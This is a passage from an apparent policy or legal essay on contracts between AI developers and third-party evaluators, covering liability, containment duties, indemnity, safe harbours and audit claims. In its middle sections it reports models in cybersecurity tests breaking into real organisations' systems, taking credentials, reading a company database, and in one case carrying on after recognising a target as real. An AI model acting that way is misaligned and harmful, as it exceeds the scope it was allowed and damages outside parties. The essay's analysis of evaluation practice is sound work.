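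Expert determination suits disputes about capabilities because the expert can run the model. English courts rarely overturn an expert's decision unless the expert acted dishonestly or answered a different question from the one the parties asked. However, the decision is binding only as a term of the contract, so if the loser ignores it, the winner has to sue. Courts in most countries will enforce an arbitrator's award directly. The parties could agree that anyone who fails to follow the expert's decision must pay a fixed sum for each day of delay.

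### Why people outside the contract usually cannot sue on it

A person harmed by a model generally cannot enforce the developer's promise to its evaluator, because courts generally allow only the parties to enforce a contract. In *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), a water company had promised a city enough pressure at its fire hydrants, but the pressure was too low during a fire that destroyed a warehouse. New York's highest court rejected the warehouse owner's claim because the company had made its promise to the city and had not agreed to be liable to each resident.

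The parties can give outsiders a right to sue, but commercial contracts often rule it out expressly. A developer with hundreds of millions of users would have good reason to refuse, since one fault could bring claims from all of them. A narrower option is to let a trustee sue for a fixed sum on the public's behalf, as a trustee did for Celgene's shareholders.

Victims can still sue for negligence, which doesn't depend on a contract. They have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, acted carelessly and caused their injury. The developer's agreements may be useful evidence of which precautions it thought sensible.

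Evaluators are harder to hold liable. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), the same New York court held that accountants who had carelessly approved a company's accounts were not liable in negligence to a lender that relied on those accounts. The judges feared that one mistake could create unlimited claims from strangers. Courts are more willing to hold a careless inspector liable when somebody is physically hurt.

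### Evaluations that reached real organisations

In 2026, some evaluations themselves caused harm. Irregular, an Israeli security firm, ran tests in which models had to break into simulated networks and find hidden information. Anthropic and OpenAI had told their models they had no internet access, but the test machines were online. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google entered the systems of real organisations.

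Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three such incidents, found in a review of 141,006 test runs. In the most serious one, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. These cases were separate from the Hugging Face break-in, which began in OpenAI's test environment.

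The companies described the set-up differently. The table draws on Anthropic's account, OpenAI (2026), Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, and The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

| Company | Its account of the set-up | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A "misunderstanding" with Irregular, with missed precautions on both sides | Anthropic published a report on 30 July |
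| OpenAI | A misconfigured test environment | OpenAI published a report on 4 August |
| Meta | "A misconfiguration by Irregular" | Meta confirmed a press report on 5 August |
| Google | The model thought the real sites were part of the test, and stopped | Google confirmed a press report on 18 September |

Irregular said the cases were the same problem with its evaluation environment and stressed that no model had broken out of a sealed system. It declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients when asked for *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular later said it had fixed all known problems and had told every affected developer in late July.

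These descriptions could lead to different legal results. On Meta's version, Irregular breached the contract if it had promised to keep the machines offline. If each company thought the other would check the connection, Anthropic's version describes a gap in the agreement. The public statements don't show what each company had promised.

The models' behaviour also complicates the matter. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. An evaluator that left a connection open could reasonably argue that the developer's model should have stopped. One of Anthropic's models did stop once it concluded that its target was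 real, while an older one recognised a real system and carried on.

Anthropic also wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a generous way to plan repairs, but it is not an admission that Anthropic owes all the damages. American courts generally don't let people use later repairs to prove negligence, but this rule may not protect a written analysis of what went wrong. The parties could agree not to use each other's incident reports in claims between themselves, so that neither has a reason to write a vague one, but the agreement would not bind victims.

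Criminal liability seems less likely than civil claims. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media in *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent* that prosecutors must investigate once a victim files a criminal complaint. But prosecutors in the United States and Britain have discretion, and the main hacking offences there require intent or knowledge, which would be hard to prove against a company that believed its test machines were offline. None of the companies that Martin asked would say whether victims were considering legal action or whether the police had contacted them. Google did notify the authorities, according to the Hindustan Times article *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*.

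### Containment and notice

The party that runs the test machines should be responsible for containing the model, because it can inspect and disconnect them. The contract should specify the steps as well as the goal. Before each series of tests, the evaluator could try to reach an outside address from every machine and save the results, and the developer could refuse to start until it had seen them. If a model later reached the internet, an arbitrator could check whether both parties had followed these steps without deciding what "adequate isolation" means.

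Some tests require internet access, so a promise to stay offline would not cover every test. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government evaluator, gave models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol model and another developer's models then acted outside the simulated network. AISI had named the systems in scope but had not told the models how they could use the open internet. It noticed the activity only three days after the evaluation began, then stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour. For such a test, the parties need a list of permitted outside actions and someone who watches the model and can stop it.

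A duty to report incidents has the same weakness as a duty to report new abilities, because nobody can report what they haven't noticed. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI two days later. Those delays were short, but the earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and Google didn't learn until the end of July about break-ins that had happened in May.

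A deliberate search of test records can still miss an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first review overlooked a set of test records. In August, staff collecting records for METR found a fourth incident, which had occurred in January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. A contract should therefore require someone to check network logs during the test and give notice within, say, 24 hours of any credible sign of trouble.

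The evaluator also has to notify other clients that use the same environment. An ordinary confidentiality clause might stop an evaluator from warning Google about a fault it had discovered while working for Anthropic. The parties could allow the evaluator to describe the fault to other clients without naming the developer. They should also agree on when to disclose a fault publicly. Google told the three companies whose systems its model had entered but saw no need to tell the public, because the model had done no damage. Other evaluators might have wanted to know about the fault.

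### Indemnity and insurance

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. A developer could ask its evaluator to indemnify it against any claim arising from a test, but the promise is worth only what the evaluator can pay. Griffin and Metz report that Irregular raised $80 million in 2025 and has annual revenue in the millions. A single intrusion into a hospital or bank could cost more than that.

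Making the developer pay for everything would weaken the evaluator's reason to be careful. Suppose a connection check costs $100,000 and cuts the chance of a harmful intrusion from 2% to 0.5%. If an intrusion causes $20 million of harm on average, the check prevents $300,000 of expected harm. An evaluator that pays only the first $5 million of any loss saves just $75,000, so it would do better financially to skip the check. The check pays for itself only if the evaluator is liable for about $6.7 million or more.

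The parties could divide the losses as follows:

- If the evaluator skips an agreed containment step, it pays the first $10 million of outsiders' claims and carries insurance for that amount.
- The developer pays the rest. It pays everything if the evaluator followed all the steps.
- A party that knowingly conceals an incident pays all the losses that result from the delay.

Under the second term, the developer bears the cost of abilities that neither party foresaw. That seems right, because the developer knows the model best, decides whether to remove its safeguards, and profits from the eventual release. A developer might object that an evaluator could follow every step and still run a foolish test. The parties could address this by making the test scenario subject to the developer's approval.

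Insurers may be reluctant to sell this cover because they have few past claims to estimate the risk from. Many liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so a policy that lapsed in June would not cover a January intrusion discovered in August. The contract could require cover to continue for two years after the last test. Whatever the parties agree, an injured organisation can still sue either of them, and an indemnity only determines which one ultimately pays.

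### Protection for good-faith evaluators

Evaluators also face legal risk from the developer. Testing a model can mean breaking its terms of use or getting around its security, and an evaluator that fears a lawsuit may test less or soften its conclusions. Charnock and colleagues suggest a contractual safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. They cite a 2020 recommendation by the American cybersecurity agency CISA that organisations treat good-faith security research as authorised when it follows their published policies. They also cite a 2024 proposal by Longpre and colleagues for a technical safe harbour, which would stop developers from suspending the accounts of researchers who test their models.

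A safe harbour binds only the party that grants it. In 2019, police in Iowa arrested two security testers inside a county courthouse. The state's court administration had hired them to test the building, but county officials had not agreed to the test. Prosecutors dropped the charges months later. Similarly, Anthropic can permit an evaluator to attack Anthropic's systems but not those of third parties, and it can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges.

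The scope of a test is difficult to define when the model, rather than the evaluator, determines the next step. If protection ends whenever a test leaves the agreed boundary, an evaluator could lose it because the model had an ability nobody expected. It would be fairer to protect an evaluator that set up the test as agreed and stopped it promptly, whatever the model did in between.

An evaluator acting in good faith can still be careless, for example by forgetting to disconnect a machine. If the safe harbour covered all good-faith conduct, it would cancel the evaluator's share of the losses under the indemnity. The parties can prevent this by limiting the safe harbour to the developer's claims about the testing itself, such as claims for copying, circumvention or breach of the terms of use, and letting the indemnity cover harm to outsiders.

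Charnock and colleagues also want the agreement to cover what happens if a court orders the evaluator to hand over documents. The evaluator would notify the developer where the law allows and ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. They also recommend preserving whistleblowing rights. A 2016 US statute protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. A dangerous capability may not violate any law, so the agreement should separately list the officials whom an evaluator may warn about such a capability.

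### When reputation keeps a promise

Since these remedies are slow and incomplete, the parties often rely on each other's wish to keep working together. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood extra days on site that it had not promised. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy study promises that no court can enforce but that people keep because they value future dealings, in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (2002).

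Suppose breaking a promise brings a one-off gain T and ends a relationship worth S a year. S is the value beyond what the party could get elsewhere once the other side no longer trusts it. Let δ be the weight a party puts on next year compared with this year, which reflects both its patience and the chance that the relationship will continue. Next year's S is worth δS today, the following year's is worth δ²S, and so on. The sum is δS/(1 − δ), so the party keeps its promise if

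T ≤ δS/(1 − δ)

At δ = 0.9, the relationship can withstand a temptation of up to 9S. At δ = 0.6, the limit is only 1.5S.

A jump in capabilities can change both sides of this condition. A stronger model earns more, so the developer gains more by releasing it before the evaluator finishes. The developer may also expect a less stable future, in which the evaluator's methods are obsolete, a regulator has taken over, or a large technical lead has made the evaluator's approval unnecessary. In the following example, the relationship is worth $50 million a year to the developer.

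| | T = $60 million | T = $300 million |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.9 (limit of $450 million) | Keeps the promise | Keeps the promise |
| δ = 0.6 (limit of $75 million) | Keeps the promise | Breaks the promise |

A developer would keep its promise if only one of these changes happened. Even a developer with a perfect record might therefore break its word the first time both happen together, with little warning from its earlier behaviour. In Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's model, a promise has to withstand the strongest temptation that can arise, not just the average one.

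The relationship may also become more valuable as models become more dangerous, because customers have more reason to want an outside check. In the worst case in the table, S would have to quadruple to $200 million for the developer to keep its promise. A deposit could have the same effect. If the developer would forfeit $225 million by releasing early, its net gain would fall to $75 million, which is just within the limit. But the evaluator would have to prove the breach to claim the deposit, so a deposit can enforce a release date but not a promise to "cooperate fully".

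The condition also assumes that the other side notices the breach. If it notices only half the time, the limit halves.

The Irregular incidents are modest evidence of how clients in this market respond to failure. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they looked forward to working with the firm again. Forgiving an honest mistake is sensible, because a partnership that ended after every accident would be worth little to either side. But both companies may also have had few alternatives, and an evaluator that is hard to replace risks less by disappointing its client.

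### The White House accord

Developers can also make promises to the public. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Its terms make it unenforceable in court. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

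The accord is weaker than a contract in that an evaluator that loses its access cannot sue under it. The main penalty for ignoring the accord is the loss of goodwill with the government and customers, so the repeated-dealing condition applies here too, and δ depends partly on how long the White House stays interested.

Government policy on AI can change quickly. In July 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to manage the risks of their models, and the Biden administration said it was preparing an executive order and would seek legislation, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eighteen months later, the next president revoked the resulting order.

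Still, a public promise can lead to enforceable ones. OpenAI took on evaluators in November, partly to fulfil the accord, and they can hold the company to their signed agreements. Journalists and customers can also compare a company's conduct with the accord, which makes a broken promise easier to notice.

### False claims about audits

A company that describes its audits to the public is making a statement of fact, which can have legal consequences if it is false, even if the underlying promise has none. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. It has to show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone suffered harm. Tom's Guide reports that the FTC has opened an industry-wide investigation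 of AI developers.

The FTC has used this power over false claims about independent checks. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, told the public that it rechecked them every year. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 annual checks between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled in 2014 and paid $200,000.

Similar claims about AI audits could be easy to test. If a developer advertises that "independent experts test every model before release" and they tested only seven of its last ten, records can disprove the claim without any measurement of what the models can do. A literally true statement can also mislead, such as saying an evaluator "reviewed" a model when the evaluator had spent three days on a weaker version. The FTC would find it much harder to disprove "our safeguards are adequate", because that is largely an opinion about uncertain capabilities.

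If a developer sincerely announces an audit for next year and then cancels it, the developer has broken a promise, but the announcement was true when it was made. The announcement is deceptive if the developer never intended to hold the audit or leaves the announcement on its website after cancelling.

The penalties are also limited. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order against further deception and seek fines if the company breaks it. Consumers can't sue under the FTC's statute, though many state laws let them sue over deceptive practices. Investors have a stronger claim if a prospectus contains a false statement that matters to the value of the shares, because American law doesn't require them to prove that the company meant to mislead them. That claim covers investors' losses, not those of people the model has harmed.

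A developer can reduce its exposure to all these claims by disclosing less about its audits. Lawyers may well advise this, and the public would learn less even from honest companies. A duty to publish, like the one in the Illinois audit law, limits that option because the developer must make some statement that others can check.
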